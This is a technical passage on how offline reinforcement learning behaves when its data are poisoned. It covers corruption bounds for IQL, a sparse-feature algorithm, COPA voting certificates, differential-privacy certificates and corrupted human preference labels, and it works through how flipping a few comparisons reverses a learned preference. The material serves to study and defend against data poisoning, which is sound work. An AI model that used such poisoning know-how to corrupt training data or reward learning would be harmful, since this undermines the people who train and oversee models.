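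The proof relies on IQL imitating recorded actions with weights that depend exponentially on their estimated advantage, so a limited shift in the targets changes the weights by a limited factor. The average divergence between the two imitated policies is at most proportional to $\zeta/N$, and the difference in their action probabilities grows with the square root of that divergence. A wrong action can reduce the return by up to its maximum, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and mistakes can occur throughout an episode, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

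With $\gamma = 0.99$, $M = 1$ and $\zeta/N = 0.3$, the corruption term is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{0.01^2}\sqrt{0.3} \approx 11{,}000\,R_{\max}.$$

No return can exceed $100R_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The term falls below $100R_{\max}$ only if $\zeta/N$ is less than 0.000025, which is one unit of corruption per 40,000 records.

A corruption rate of 30% can also make $\zeta/N$ much larger than 0.3. $\zeta$ measures the largest shift under any possible value function, so in a simulator without randomness, even a slightly wrong next state can count as a shift of $100R_{\max}$. If $R_{\max} = 1$ and 30% of the next states are wrong, $\zeta/N$ is 60 and the corruption term is about 155,000.

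The theorem also assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function, so it doesn't cover the main damage that false next states did in the experiments, which was to distort the value targets. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption with an argument that relies on infinite data and noise that averages to zero, but an adversary's noise need not average to zero.

The corruption term in the bound scales with the square root of $\zeta/N$, the average corruption per record, so reducing $\zeta/N$ by a factor of 100 reduces the term by a factor of 10. The term disappears with more data only if $\zeta/N$ approaches zero, which doesn't happen when a fixed 30% of the records are wrong.

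### When only a few features matter

A bound that grows with the number of features, $d$, is useless for models with more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions, and the learner doesn't know which. The lower bound of order $d\epsilon$ doesn't apply to these problems, because its proof relies on a task in which any feature could matter.

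If the data cover only one good policy, the penalties in robust value iteration can become so large in this setting that the standard guarantee is useless, even with clean data. The penalty at each state-action pair has to allow for the worst possible choice of relevant features. That choice can differ from pair to pair, so the penalties become much larger than any single set of features would justify.

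Tran and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that resembles PSPI. For a given policy, it looks for the lowest value at the starting state that is consistent with the data. The estimate has to be pessimistic only at that state, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate penalty for every pair.

With enough data, the loss is at most of order $H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\epsilon}$. Suppose $s = 5$ of $d = 10{,}000$ features matter and the adversary alters a fraction $\epsilon = 0.01$ of the trajectories. Then $\sqrt{s\epsilon}$ is about 0.22, while $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$ would be 10. The bound is still very loose because of the factor $H^3$. For $H = 10$ steps and $\kappa = 1$, the bound is about 220, although the highest possible return is 10.

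The regression method behind this result takes too much computation to be practical for large problems. A faster method replaces $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ with $\epsilon^{1/4}$, which raises that factor from 0.1 to about 0.32 when 1% of the trajectories are corrupted. Even with the faster method, Tran and colleagues don't know how to compute the pessimistic value efficiently without further assumptions about the data.

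### Certificates for one dataset

Researchers can calculate certificates for a particular dataset, training method and number of changes to the data. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certification framework for poisoned offline RL data, which offers two kinds of certificate. An action certificate shows that the policy would choose the same action in a given state despite the poisoning, and a return certificate gives a lower limit on total reward.

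COPA assigns each trajectory to one of several separate groups based only on that trajectory's contents. It trains one policy on each group, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue. Each changed vote can reduce the lead of 20 by two, so nine changes can't overturn the decision. An attacker could therefore add nine trajectories without changing the decision, but the certificate covers only four replacements, because each replacement counts as one removal and one addition.

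The lead is often smallest when a mistake would be serious, such as just before the ball reaches the paddle in the video game Pong. Wu and colleagues therefore also pool the policies' votes over several recent steps, which helps when the right action changes slowly.

To certify a return, COPA works out which actions an attacker could force at each step, follows every resulting path and takes the lowest total reward. This requires an environment that responds the same way each time and a finite set of actions, so it can't be used on the hopper, whose torques are continuous.

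Voting requires splitting the data among the policies, so each one learns from less of it. If 2,000 trajectories are split into 50 groups, each policy trains on only about 40. Using more groups can make the vote harder to overturn, but each policy may become worse at the task.

Liu and colleagues extend certification to continuous actions and random environments by using differential privacy, which limits how much individual records can affect a result. Their method adds calibrated noise during training, so poisoning a limited number of records or trajectories can change the probability of learning any particular set of policies by only a limited amount.

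For returns between 0 and $b$, one version of their guarantee is

$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-\eta}\big(J_{\text{clean}} - b\delta\big),$$

where $\eta$ and $\delta$ describe the strength of the privacy guarantee for the number of changes considered. If the clean method averages 80 out of 100, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the average after poisoning is at least about 48. At $\eta = 2$, it is only about 11. Allowing for more poisoned data generally increases $\eta$, and keeping it low requires more noise, which can make the clean policy worse.

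Liu and colleagues report that their method limits the performance loss to 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with up to 0.008% of the data for COPA. Their guarantee applies to the return averaged over the randomness of training, so a policy from a single run could do worse. Estimating that average requires training several policies, which adds computing time.

Readers also need the clean score to interpret a certificate. A policy that ignored its training data would have a perfect stability certificate, because poisoning could never change it. Similarly, an action certificate shows that poisoning won't change the choice to brake, but not that braking is right.

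### Corrupted human preferences

Yang and colleagues cite incorrect human feedback as one reason to study corruption. People who label data may make mistakes or deliberately reward harmful responses. But when the labels are comparisons between two clips, an error first affects a learned reward function, which can then assign wrong rewards to clips that no one compared. None of the guarantees above directly covers this extra step.

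The argument behind the lower bound suggests that targeted errors could be dangerous here too. Suppose 1,000 comparisons cover 100 pairs of behaviours, with ten answers for each pair. If all ten people agree about one pair, flipping six of their answers, or 0.6% of the data, reverses the result.

Random errors can also cause harm, even with unlimited data. A common model assumes that the difference in reward between two clips is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose people prefer clip A to a neutral clip 99% of the time, and clip B to the same neutral clip 90% of the time. If 30% of the answers are flipped at random, the learned rewards change as follows.

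| | Preferred to neutral | Learned reward | Preferred after flips | Learned reward after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 99% | 4.6 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| Clip B | 90% | 2.2 | 66% | 0.66 |

A still beats B after the flips, but the gap is much smaller. With correct answers, doing A once is worth slightly more than doing B twice (4.6 against 4.4). After the flips, doing B twice is worth more (about 1.3 against 0.8), so the best policy can change. Reversing the sign of 30% of numerical rewards at random doesn't have this effect. A learner that knew the error rate could correct for the flips, but the dataset may again not provide that information.

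False preferences don't change the recorded states and actions, so the survival instinct may still help if the trajectories have a strong positive bias, as it does when rewards are wrong for other reasons.
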